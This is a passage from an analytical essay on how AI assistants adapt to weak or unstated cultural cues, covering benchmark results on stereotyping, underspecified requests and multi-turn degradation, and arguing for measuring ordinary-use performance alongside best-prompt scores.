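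Some of the shortfall probably comes from the scoring. An average Chinese persona follows about eight norms and rejects about eight. The Chinese list includes avoiding appointments on dates that contain a 4 and being reluctant to donate organs. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.2 had rated relevant to more than 90% of the norms, but a doctor asked about a skin complaint would be unlikely to mention organ donation. An answer that met every recommendation would read like a list of stereotypes. The researchers report no scores for human advisers, so it is unclear what a good score would be.

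The judging is also shaky. On a sample of 50 responses, the judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with the other 62%, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% agreement on a yes-or-no judgement. The judge was also instructed to lean towards a fail in ambiguous cases, which probably lowers the follow rate.

Even so, the objection about weak evidence doesn't excuse the models' behaviour here. Of the 95 norms, 59 concern practices such as diet, which the personas stated directly in their conversations. The personas didn't name their culture, but a user who says "I eat halal food" has given direct evidence of a personal preference. Caution about stereotypes wouldn't justify giving that user a diet plan with pork in it.

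### What models infer from names and hobbies

Ignoring weak cues is harder to defend because models do not actually ignore them. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) had seven chat models recommend American universities and neighbourhoods in response to about 120,000 synthetic requests. Some users stated their race. Others mentioned something people associate with a racial group, such as a sport or an organisation, or wrote in a dialect. The researchers then looked up the share of students or residents in each recommended place who belonged to the user's group.

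Stating a race changed the recommendations most. Mentioning something associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had very little. When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the list, the models answered yes in at most 7.7% of the cases where the user had only hinted at it. In the cases where GPT-4o denied any influence, the neighbourhoods it recommended to Black users averaged 15.9% Black residents, compared with 12.5% for users who had given no sign of their race. The difference is small, but it means that a user can't find out about the adaptation by asking, because the model has no list for a different user to compare with its own.

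Adapting to a stated identity also had a drawback. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities in the study. Recommending the same few neighbourhoods to every user who mentions being Black is stereotyping, even if they are pleasant places to live.

Names work similarly. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked models for suggestions using 900 names from 30 countries. Adding a name made the suggestions more specific to a culture, and the models tended to link a name shared by several countries to just one of them. This is a particular problem for families who have moved between countries or come from more than one.

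In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied three small open models during conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to identify the user's group. After six rounds about stereotypically Asian interests such as miso soup, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

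Direct questions hardly revealed any of this. When a user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user with some vaguely Asian interests asked for a story about themselves at a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote specifically about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an identity didn't always correct the mistake. When users gave their gender and then discussed hobbies stereotypical of another gender, the probe read the wrong gender from Llama up to 38.6% of the time. Neplenbroek and colleagues could push the models back towards the stated identity by changing their activations. Pushing them towards having no information about the user made their stories and advice mention the stereotyped group even more often. Six stereotyped topics in a row is more than most conversations contain. A probe can also detect information that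 a model doesn't use, though the festival story shows that a model sometimes does use it.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. The prompts asked about symptoms, salaries and legal rights, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The researchers measured how far each cue moved the answer to each prompt, then correlated these shifts. The shifts depended more on how a prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled. Shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while shifts from different types of cue for the same group had a correlation of about 0.66.

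Names and past conversations produced almost no average difference between Black and White users. Dialect and stated race often did, and in GPT-5.2's legal advice the direction of the difference depended on the cue. Dialect changes the wording of the whole question, while a name only adds a line before it, so some of dialect's effect may come from the wording. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six types of cue across seven models in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. Results were mostly similar across cues, but differed enough to change conclusions about bias.

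These results give the objection some support. Race has no bearing on whether someone with unexplained weight loss should see a doctor, so an assistant should ignore the cue. The results also give a reason to test adaptation with more than one kind of cue, since a model that passes with names could fail with dialect.

### Applying a norm to the wrong people

An assistant can also adapt too much. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 21 models know whom a norm applies to. About 70% of its 3,323 norms are specific to one of 49 countries, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, and the rest are universal, such as the ban on torture.

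When the models labelled each norm as universal or specific, none labelled more than 8% of the specific norms as universal. When they were asked whether a norm belonged to the culture of one country at a time, the worst model answered yes for at least one wrong country on 33% of the specific norms. That figure probably overstates the problem, because one of the wrong countries always came from the same region as the right one, and neighbouring countries share customs. For example, upright chopsticks are taboo in Japan too, so a model that answered yes for Japan would be marked wrong for a true answer.

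The opposite mistake, treating a universal norm as specific to a culture, was more common. GPT-4.1 labelled 70% of the universal norms this way. In another test, models had to assess statements that contained an error. They accepted the error or added a new one in 2% to 17% of cases when the statement presented a local custom as universal, but in 44% to 87% when it presented a universal protection as a local custom.

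This second mistake could be serious in medicine. An assistant might correctly infer that a patient's family usually takes part in medical decisions, but then treat the patient's consent as optional. It could instead respect the family's role by suggesting that she bring a relative to the appointment if she wants to. Liang and colleagues used English statements about norms, without weak cues, so their results show which mistakes models are prone to, but not how often a greeting would trigger one.

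A model can also read too much into the words themselves. *Born Pragmatic, Trained to Hallucinate?* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents PaCE, a benchmark of over 3,000 sentences that each appear in two contexts. For example, "Stop crying" soothes a baby when a nanny says it, but it is an instruction to end a program when an engineer is debugging a sound file called crying.wav. Nine models scored an average of 12.6 points lower when the literal reading was right. Telling them to be literal-minded logicians reversed the gap, so they could read literally but didn't do so by default.

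The paper attributes the gap to instruction tuning, the training that turns a model into an assistant, but its own figures show that most of the gap existed before that training. Qwen3-235B had a gap of 12.0 points before instruction tuning and 13.3 after it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 16.9 to 18.1.

PaCE is weak evidence against cultural adaptation, because it does not test culture and its largest gaps were mostly in presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted). On speech acts, such as "Can you reach the salt?", all nine models did better when the literal reading was right. Li and colleagues therefore provide no evidence that models over-interpret requests, offers and refusals, where cultures differ most visibly.

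By contrast, the models that Cao and colleagues tested tended to take remarks too literally. The researchers suggest that models favour a literal option because it shares words with the remark. The two studies are compatible if models favour the reading that usually goes with a sentence, or the one that looks most like it, and give too little weight to the particular situation. Such a model would sometimes read too much into a remark and sometimes too little.

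### Five responses to one greeting

An assistant has more choices than adapting or not adapting to a weak cue. Suppose that during Ramadan, when many Muslims don't eat or drink between dawn and sunset, a user opens with "salaam" and asks when to take a tablet that must be taken with food twice a day. (CCBench's Afghan norms include adjusting medication to the fast.) The table lists five possible responses, with invented scores for how bad each would be for a user who is fasting and for one who isn't.

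| Response | Example | Cost if fasting | Cost if not fasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | "With breakfast and dinner." | 40 | 0 |
| Adapt silently | "With a meal before dawn and a meal after sunset." | 0 | 16 |
| Adapt and say so | "I've assumed you're fasting, so take it before dawn and after sunset, with a meal." | 1 | 5 |
| Offer alternatives | "With breakfast and dinner or, if you're fasting, with the meals before dawn and after sunset." | 2 | 2 |
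| Ask | "Are you fasting at the moment?" | 4 | 4 |

The neutral answer has the highest cost because a fasting user might skip a dose. Someone who isn't fasting and gets the silently adapted answer might set an alarm for four in the morning for no reason, whereas an answer that states its assumption lets the user correct it. Offering alternatives takes the user a few seconds to read, and a question takes another turn. (A real answer should also send a fasting user to a pharmacist, since some medicines need a fixed schedule.)

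The best response depends on how likely the user is to be fasting. "Salaam" is weak evidence, partly because it is the ordinary Persian word for hello and religious and non-religious people alike use it. Suppose that 5% of the people who ask this question are fasting, that 60% of them open with "salaam", and that 3% of everyone else does too. Then:

P(fasting | "salaam") = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 0.51

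The greeting is 20 times as common among people who are fasting, and it still leaves the assistant with odds close to even. The objection is right that a greeting says little about an individual. Without the greeting, the same figures give a probability of about 2%. If the user mentioned last week that they were fasting, it might be 97%, allowing for illness or travel. With *p* for the probability that the user is fasting:

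expected cost = *p* × cost if fasting + (1 − *p*) × cost if not fasting

| Response | No greeting (2%) | "Salaam" (51%) | Mentioned fasting last week (97%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | **0.8** | 20.4 | 38.8 |
| Adapt silently | 15.7 | 7.8 | **0.5** |
| Adapt and say so | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Offer alternatives | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.0 |
| Ask | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With these penalties, staying neutral is best when *p* is below 5%, and offering alternatives is best between 5% and 75%. Adapting and saying so is best between 75% and about 92%, and adapting silently is best above that. The estimate of 51% based on the greeting is well inside the range for offering alternatives, so it could be badly wrong without changing the choice.

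The third premise withstands the objection if evaluators agree that, for users who open this way, an answer with both schedules is better than "with breakfast and dinner" alone. They can agree on this without knowing whether this particular user is fasting. But they may not always agree. Someone who finds it offensive to have a religion inferred from a greeting would object much more strongly than others to "I've assumed you're fasting", and might object more to any mention of the fast. If people who know the culture disagree that much, the premise fails and the item shouldn't be in the test.

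Whether an assistant should adapt depends as much on the stakes as on the cue. If the same user asked when to go for a walk, the neutral answer might carry a loss of 2 for a fasting user, instead of 40. The expected loss from staying neutral after the greeting would then be about 1, half that of offering alternatives, so the greeting would not justify the extra clause that it justifies in medical advice.

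Asking the user is never the best option in this example because the alternatives fit into one sentence. It would be if they were long, such as two complete drafts of Grace Tanaka's email, or numerous, such as the laws of 20 Spanish-speaking countries.

Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a model should always disclose when a user's identity has affected its answer. The example supports a slightly weaker rule. Disclosure adds little when the user has already mentioned fasting, but when the assistant has inferred from a name or a hobby that the user is fasting, the user has no other way to notice a mistake. The disclosure also has to come with the answer, because the models' later denials were unreliable.

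### Neutral for whom?

The advice "with breakfast and dinner" doesn't suit a user who is fasting, though it sounds neutral because most people eat during the day. Many other answers that sound neutral also suit only some users. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT models' answers to a values survey resembled those of Western cultures when the prompt named no culture. Naming one usually brought the answers closer to that culture's, but for 19% to 29% of countries and territories it failed to help or made the match worse.

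In Kantharuban and colleagues' experiment, White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended to them averaged 39% White residents either way. For other users, the recommendations moved towards their own group only when they revealed something about themselves. This shows that removing every sign of race from a request leaves an answer closest to what White users get. It doesn't prove that the default served other users badly, because not everyone wants to live among people of the same race.

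Sometimes an assistant can drop the assumption altogether. "With two meals, as many hours apart as you can manage" would suit users whether or not they are fasting, and it doesn't mention religion. CCBench's instructions to its judge allow for this. In one example, advice to take a medicine after the evening meal counts as respecting the fast, although it never mentions Ramadan. Such wording is better than any of the five responses because it requires no guess about the user.

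Grace Tanaka's email has no such wording, but the assistant still has to decide whether to greet Mr Satō with "Hi Kenji" or *Satō-buchō*, and how much to apologise, if at all. An assistant that writes the American version because nobody mentioned Japan is also choosing a convention for her.

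## What real users can be expected to specify

The argument's first premise, that users often leave their cultural context unstated, is a good basis for a test only if people have reasons for leaving it out or can't easily stop. Otherwise, a test that omits this context would penalise models for their users' carelessness. If an assistant writes Grace Tanaka's email the American way because she never mentioned Japan, one could say the mistake is hers, since she could have described Mr Satō and his office.

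### Why people leave context out

People often leave out context they already know. An Egyptian who asks what a wedding costs knows she means a wedding in Egypt. Like Grice's speakers, she relies on the listener to fill in the rest, which works only if the listener knows the context too.

People sometimes can't state the context because they don't recognise their own conventions as conventions. An office worker in Osaka may never have thought of a courteous opening phrase as a Japanese convention that needs mentioning. Tenzer and colleagues had to write a short etiquette lesson for their fullest prompt, which many people who follow that etiquette every day would struggle to do.

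Other users would rather not disclose their background. Someone who is fasting may want to know how to space out their tablets without telling a company's chatbot their religion. Kantharuban and colleagues' results suggest another reason not to disclose it, since Llama kept recommending the same few neighbourhoods to users who said they were Black. A model that guesses a user's religion or race from their name takes away the choice to keep it out of the conversation.

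Users don't have to supply all the context themselves. If someone asks whether the number eleven tram is running, their phone's location can show that they mean the one in Zagreb. An earlier conversation or a saved setting could show which units and currency they use. But users who keep their location private still have to type in where they are.

A follow-up question would help the Egyptian, but the office worker in Osaka might not know how to answer one, and the person who is fasting might not want to. For the last two, the model has to know the convention already or give an answer that works either way.

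### How much people put in their messages

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, randomly sampled 600 English messages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model judged more than 23% of them severely underspecified, meaning hard to answer well without the missing detail. One message asked for places to park near 72nd St without naming the city. According to Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, less serious gaps were about as common, so nearly half of the messages left something out.

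With 600 messages, sampling error is about 3.4 points either way. Labelling errors are a bigger worry, because Herlihy and colleagues checked the labelling model on synthetic messages. The 23% covers missing information of every kind, and it could overstate or understate how often cultural context is missing. "Help me ask my supervisor for two more days on a report" would probably be labelled complete, because nothing is missing if the labeller assumes an American office. The sample was in English, so it excludes users who relied on another language to hint at where they were. Many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting, and Herlihy and colleagues suspect that beginners leave out more.

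Laban and colleagues also write that people hired to reproduce complete instructions through a chat conveyed the whole instruction only 34% of the time. The figure comes from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), where it has a narrower meaning.

Chang and colleagues gave people in the United States multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and morality, and asked them to chat with an unnamed chatbot for help. They didn't ask anyone to pass on the whole question. A conversation counted towards the 34% only if the participant's first real message nearly repeated the question, the chatbot gave an answer, and the participant submitted that answer. In other words:

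0.34 = P(question repeated) × P(chatbot answers and participant submits it | question repeated)

If the second probability was 0.7, for example, about 49% of the participants' conversations began with the whole question. The 34% excludes anyone who typed out everything and then rejected a wrong answer, and anyone who gave the details over two messages, so it is a minimum for how often people conveyed the full question.

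Participants also had to retype the question, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. They reasoned, sensibly, that people with questions of their own have nothing to paste, but some participants may have shortened the question just to save typing. The details they left out were on the screen in front of them, so the experiment is evidence that people leave out things they know, but it doesn't test conventions they can't put into words.

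These studies support the premise that people often leave things out, but neither counts how often the missing detail is cultural.

### Missing information and other causes of failure

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, people using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o did alone. GPT-4o got 85% of high-school maths questions right when given their full text. People who went straight to it for help got 70%, and people without help got 41%. In conceptual physics, the corresponding figures were 97%, 84% and 55%.

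To find out why, the researchers examined over 300 conversations in which participants gave wrong answers to questions that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly 50 times out of 50. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 69% of them, the first message did not closely repeat the question, which the researchers take as evidence that rewording caused most of the errors. But up to 66% of all conversations may have begun that way, so the 69% is weak evidence without the rate for successful conversations. The stronger evidence is that GPT-4o usually failed to give the right answer when people asked these questions in their own words, though it had always answered them correctly alone.

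Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) help separate the causes further in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 UK adults read descriptions of an illness, named the likely conditions and chose a level of care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or trusted health website. When given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control group.

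It is tempting to blame the whole difference on what the participants left out. But the researchers also recorded how often each model mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation, which averaged 68.6%. That divides the loss in two:

loss before the model mentions a relevant condition = 94.9 − 68.6 = 26.3 points

loss after the model mentions one = 68.6 − 34.5 = 34.1 points, or slightly more

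More than half of the loss therefore came from participants who had seen a relevant condition but didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so choosing among them was hard.

Omission doesn't account for all of the first 26 points either. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and 16 of the opening messages gave only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. But the models also made mistakes with the information they were given. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

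In another conversation, the model recommended calling both part of an American phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. Every participant lived in the UK, where the emergency number is 999. The chat software could have supplied the country in one line of instructions, without relying on the participant to mention it.

One participant seems to have withheld information on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against it later. Privacy wasn't the reason, so this case doesn't show how often people keep quiet about their religion or background.

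The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out the missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the simulated results didn't predict which cases real people found difficult. Other experiments with simulated users may therefore also underestimate how badly conversations with real people go.

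### When the missing detail comes later

Users can add information after the first message. If Grace sees "Hi Kenji" at the top of the draft, she can explain who Mr Satō is and ask for another draft. Laban and colleagues tested how well models handle information that arrives in stages. They split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message.

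One of their examples is a maths problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that hasn't yet received the detail about melting might answer three hours, and would have to abandon that answer when this last detail arrived.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instruction was split over several messages instead of given all at once. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then rely on it too heavily.

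A further test shows how much the earlier attempts lower the score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9% when it received all the pieces in a single message and 59.1% when it received them one at a time. When the user repeated all the pieces in a final message at the end of the staged conversation, the average rose to 76.6%, still about 14 points lower than when GPT-4o received the pieces together in a fresh conversation.

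Grace might therefore get a better email by starting again than by correcting the first draft. Her task resembles the ones on which models did worse, because a new fact about the reader can change the greeting, the verbs and the apology together. By contrast, two models translated a document about as well a few sentences at a time as when they received it whole, because each new part left the earlier parts unchanged. A question about an emergency number should also be easy to correct.

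The experiment covered only English and analytical tasks, and its newest models date from early 2025. The simulated user only supplied the next fact, whereas Grace would probably say that the draft was wrong. That could make it easier for a model to change its approach.

### What models fill in for themselves

Leaving a requirement out of a prompt does no harm if the model would have met it anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They drew up 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and compared how often models met each one when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

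Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. Yet in 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They were best at guessing format requirements, such as starting with a summary, where they reached that level in 70.7% of cases. For conditional requirements (those that apply only in some situations), such as warning travellers about the weather, the figure was 22.9%. Many cultural conventions are also conditional. For example, family names and job titles suit an email to Mr Satō but would look odd in one to a supervisor in Ohio. If the pattern carries over, models will often miss these conventions unless someone states them.

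Stating every requirement can make models less likely to meet each one. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt listed 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Leaving requirements unstated still appears to be worse. Models can meet a stated requirement at most 100% of the time, so a 22.6% drop when it is unstated leaves an average of at most 77.4%, which is lower than either model's average with 19 requirements. This comparison is rough because the averages come from slightly different sets of models and prompts.

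A better strategy is to state only what the model wouldn't do by default. When Yang and colleagues used a search procedure to choose which requirements to include, prompts became over 40% shorter and worked 3.8% better. But the procedure had automatic checks for every requirement. An ordinary user would need to know the model's defaults in advance, and these can change without notice. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, one update to GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to produce it.

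The study is about developers, who write one prompt for thousands of conversations. According to the study, omissions matter less to someone who needs a single good answer and can try again. But trying again helps only if the answers vary. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* by asking three coding models for ten solutions to the same problem.

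One problem is to write a program that finds the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. The instructions don't say whether decimals count. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of either kind, but the benchmark's tests accept only the largest whole number. A user who wanted the largest whole number would get the same unwanted program every time, with no sign that the request could be read another way.

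On MBPP, the collection this problem comes from, the models gave ten matching wrong solutions to 10–11% of the original problems. When the descriptions were deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the share rose to 23–55%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of much harder problems, the share was as high as 32% with the original descriptions and did not rise when they were made less complete, so difficulty can cause the same pattern. A solution also counts as wrong if it differs from what the benchmark's author had in mind, even if the model's interpretation was reasonable, such as counting decimals as numbers. Even then, the user can't tell from a consistent answer that the model had to guess.

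### Agents that finish the job without asking

Guesses matter more when a model acts on them. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They combined five models with four harnesses (the programs that manage an agent's tools and context) and ran each pair on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the rules were unclear or unstated. The table gives average results for the complete version and the three with something unstated.

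| What the request left out | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered its questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The rules, such as which files are off limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The scoring explains much of the zero in the last row. The researchers judged every run by the rules of the complete version, including rules that the agent had never seen. The design also partly explains the low scores for unstated goals, because some agents stopped to ask what the user wanted, received no reply, and were counted as failures.

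The last column estimates what would have happened if the agents' questions had been answered. The researchers replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version. This assumes that the answer would have supplied everything missing. Even so, answered questions would recover 24.1 of the 64 points lost when the goal was missing, 9.6 of the 57.1 lost when context was missing, and only 3.2 of the 76.5 lost when the rules were missing.

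Getting answers to their questions would help agents most where they couldn't finish without more information. When only the rules were missing, they could finish and usually did. The tasks had nothing to do with culture, but an unstated convention is similar to an unstated rule in that an assistant can finish without knowing it. For example, it can write and send a complete email to Mr Satō without asking how people address him.

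The results also bear on the argument's second premise, that how well a model performs with explicit instructions is a poor guide to how well it performs without them. The two GPT-5.6 models did best when the instructions were complete, but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models when scores were averaged across the incomplete versions.

### What benchmark builders take out

Benchmark builders have good reason to avoid incomplete items, because if a question has two reasonable answers and the answer key accepts only one, a model can lose a point for being right. The doctors who wrote Bean and colleagues' cases revised them until they agreed that the best level of care was "unambiguous to a trained professional". Chang and colleagues used only questions that had passed two rounds of checks for errors. CAPRI's designers left out British questions about distance, which have no single right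 unit. Such checks aren't perfect, and the problem about the mixed list remained in a benchmark that researchers generally assume is well specified.

Removing these items makes the scores more reliable, but it also makes the test less like the messages people send. Suppose model A answers 90% of complete requests well and 40% of incomplete ones, while model B manages 88% and 60%. If *u* is the share of requests that are incomplete:

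A's score = 90 − 50*u*

B's score = 88 − 28*u*

A scores higher on a benchmark with no incomplete items, but B is better in use once *u* exceeds 2/22, or about 9%. At the 23% that Herlihy and colleagues found, B would lead by about three points. The scores are invented, but they show that "often" in the first premise doesn't have to mean "usually". When two models are close on complete requests, which one is more useful can depend on a modest share of incomplete ones.

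### Who pays for a better prompt

Users can learn to mention their country, just as people learned to write search queries. This may not take much effort, since in Tenzer and colleagues' study just describing the reader brought most of the benefit of the full etiquette lesson. Laban and colleagues mention that some programmers already start new conversations whenever they can. The researchers recommend that users whose conversation has gone wrong ask the model to gather everything they have said and take the result to a new one, but admit this is cumbersome.

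Experience doesn't seem to teach people which details to include. When Yang and colleagues collected requirements from prompts that developers had already written, models met 65.2% of them even when the prompt left them out. The developers had apparently put much of their effort into instructions the model didn't need. Ordinary users get less feedback than developers, and someone who has never seen an email in the right style may not know that a better one was possible.

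Some users also have to specify more than others. A user whose conventions match the model's defaults can get a suitable answer from a one-sentence prompt, while someone with different conventions has to explain them, possibly in every new conversation. A saved setting would reduce the repetition, but that user would still have to find out what to put in it.

Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) suggests that many people get around the problem in another way, by switching languages. In its survey of 81 people from over 22 countries, 89.5% (about 60) of those whose main language wasn't English said they used a different language with AI, mostly English. They did so mainly because they expected better and more accurate answers.

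Cohere sells multilingual models, so it has an interest in the problem. It recruited the respondents through social media and research contacts. Half of them worked in technology or engineering, where people often use English anyway, and most were fluent in it. The survey can't show how common switching to English is among users in general. It also largely misses people who don't know enough English to switch, for whom a gap in quality matters most.

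Users who switch to English remove one of the few cues the model had about their country. A question in Croatian suggests Croatia, while the same question in English could come from anywhere. Switching may also make answers about local matters worse, since the strongest models in Zhang and colleagues' study did better on most of them in the local language. A user who changes to English for better code or clearer explanations may lose accuracy on questions about home and have to name the country to regain it.

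A location setting would solve some of the problems respondents described. One had asked in Kajkavian, a dialect of Croatian, whether the number eleven tram was running, and couldn't get an answer. The same person found that they could use any nickname for a Toronto subway line when asking about it in English. Another had asked in English about the average cost of a wedding and received figures that didn't fit Egypt. But a location setting would help much less with creative writing, translation and writing to other people, which were the most common answers when Cohere asked which tasks people avoided because AI lacked cultural awareness.

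## What counts as a capability in a deployed assistant

Suppose an assistant writes a good email to Mr Satō after a short lesson in Japanese etiquette, but an awkward one without the lesson. Whether it "can" write such emails depends on which of three measures we use.

| Measure | What it records | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Best-prompt score | The result with the best prompt anyone has found | Estimating what someone could make the model do |
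| Ordinary-use score | The average result of the requests people really send | Claims about how well the assistant serves its users |
| Cue profile | A separate result for each strength of cue | Finding where the assistant fails, and predicting how it would serve other users |

Safety testers need the best-prompt score because someone who wants a model's help with phishing can try hundreds of prompts and needs only one to work. The testers have to look for that prompt first. But a company that advertises an assistant for business Japanese is making a claim about the service its users will get, and Grace Tanaka will judge that claim by the reply to one hurried line. The best-prompt score measures only what she might get if she knew what to ask for.

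The ordinary-use score depends on the users as well as the model:

ordinary-use score = Σ (share of requests with cue strength c × score at cue strength c), summed over all c

The same assistant can score differently in two offices because staff in one explain more in their requests than staff in the other. Anyone who has the cue profile and knows how their users write can calculate the ordinary-use score, but nobody can recover the profile from that score, because it is an average.

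*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the notation f|A ≈ g to mean that model f has capability g over a set of inputs A. For example, an assistant might be advertised as able to write suitably to a Japanese department head (g), without any mention that A contains only requests that explain the etiquette.

A model's score with the best prompt measures capability in the strict sense, while its score in ordinary use reflects both the model's propensities and its users' habits. Mor-Lan and colleagues never name a country in their LocQA questions. They argue that evaluators should test propensities as well as capabilities, because a prompt that names the place acts as an "oracle" and hides what the model would have assumed.

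### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar, so a failure of performance doesn't show a lack of competence.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) distinguish what a language model can do from how it performs under particular conditions. They imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. Harding and Sharadin treat a model's prompt as a background condition, like the lighting. Adding worked examples to a prompt, or asking the model to reason step by step, often improves its results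 without changing the model. They propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried".

On this account, an assistant that fails under weak cues may still have the ability. But the comparison with lighting works less well for pragmatics than for vases, because the light has nothing to do with whether a vase is a forgery, whereas a cue is part of what the assistant has to interpret. A new employee might write perfect Japanese once a colleague has explained who the reader is and how humble to sound. If the employee never notices when humility is needed, they lack something the colleague has.

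In *On Communicative Competence* (1972), the anthropologist and linguist Dell Hymes argued against Chomsky that knowing a language includes knowing when to speak, what to say to whom, and how to say it. Hymes therefore counted as competence much of what Chomsky had set aside as performance. By Hymes's standard, adapting to a weak cue is itself an ability, and a prompt that replaces the cue with an instruction tests a different one.

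### Maximum and typical performance

In *Essentials of Psychological Testing*, a textbook first published in 1949, the psychologist Lee Cronbach divided tests into those of maximum performance, such as intelligence tests, which measure how well people do at their best, and those of typical performance, such as personality questionnaires, which measure what they usually do.

In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli applied the distinction to work. They compared supermarket cashiers' speed and accuracy in a short test, in which the cashiers knew they were being measured, with records from ordinary shifts. The two were only weakly related, so a manager who hired the fastest cashiers in the test would not reliably have got the fastest ones on ordinary shifts. The argument's second premise is the same kind of claim about assistants.

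The researchers also described the conditions for a test of maximum performance: people know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the test is short enough for them to keep up the effort. These conditions mostly concern motivation, so the analogy with language models fails here. A model doesn't slow down over a working day as a person might. Its nearest equivalent to effort is the amount of reasoning it does before answering, which the developer or user usually controls.

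An explicit prompt also gives the model information as well as encouragement, as if the examiner had read out the prices to the cashiers. A person who has had to rewrite an email to Mr Satō will probably remember how to address him next time, but a model without stored memory won't carry the correction into a new conversation.

"Best" can also mean the best of several attempts, which is a poor test of ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. Given enough attempts, it would produce a perfect email, but nobody would say it can write one, so their definition requires reliable success.

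*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measures ability and reliability separately. The ceiling is the share of tasks that a model completes on at least one attempt, and the floor is the share it completes on every attempt. In the paper's invented example, a model attempts ten tasks four times each. It completes nine of them at least once but none all four times, so its ceiling is 90% and its floor is 0%. The ceiling matters for misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. It matters much less to someone who needs a message written in Japanese but doesn't know the language, because they can't tell which draft to send.

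### Two invented assistants

An example with made-up numbers shows how far the measures can disagree. Assistant A scores 95 when the prompt states the cultural context and 30 when the context is only implied. Assistant B scores 80 and 70. If *e* is the share of requests that are explicit, their ordinary-use scores are:

A = 95*e* + 30(1 − *e*) = 30 + 65*e*

B = 80*e* + 70(1 − *e*) = 70 + 10*e*

If 20% of requests name the culture explicitly, A averages 43 and B averages 72. A scores 15 points higher than B on explicit requests but 40 points lower on the rest, so they tie when about 73% of requests are explicit. A benchmark that always names the culture would rank A first, although most users would be better off with B.

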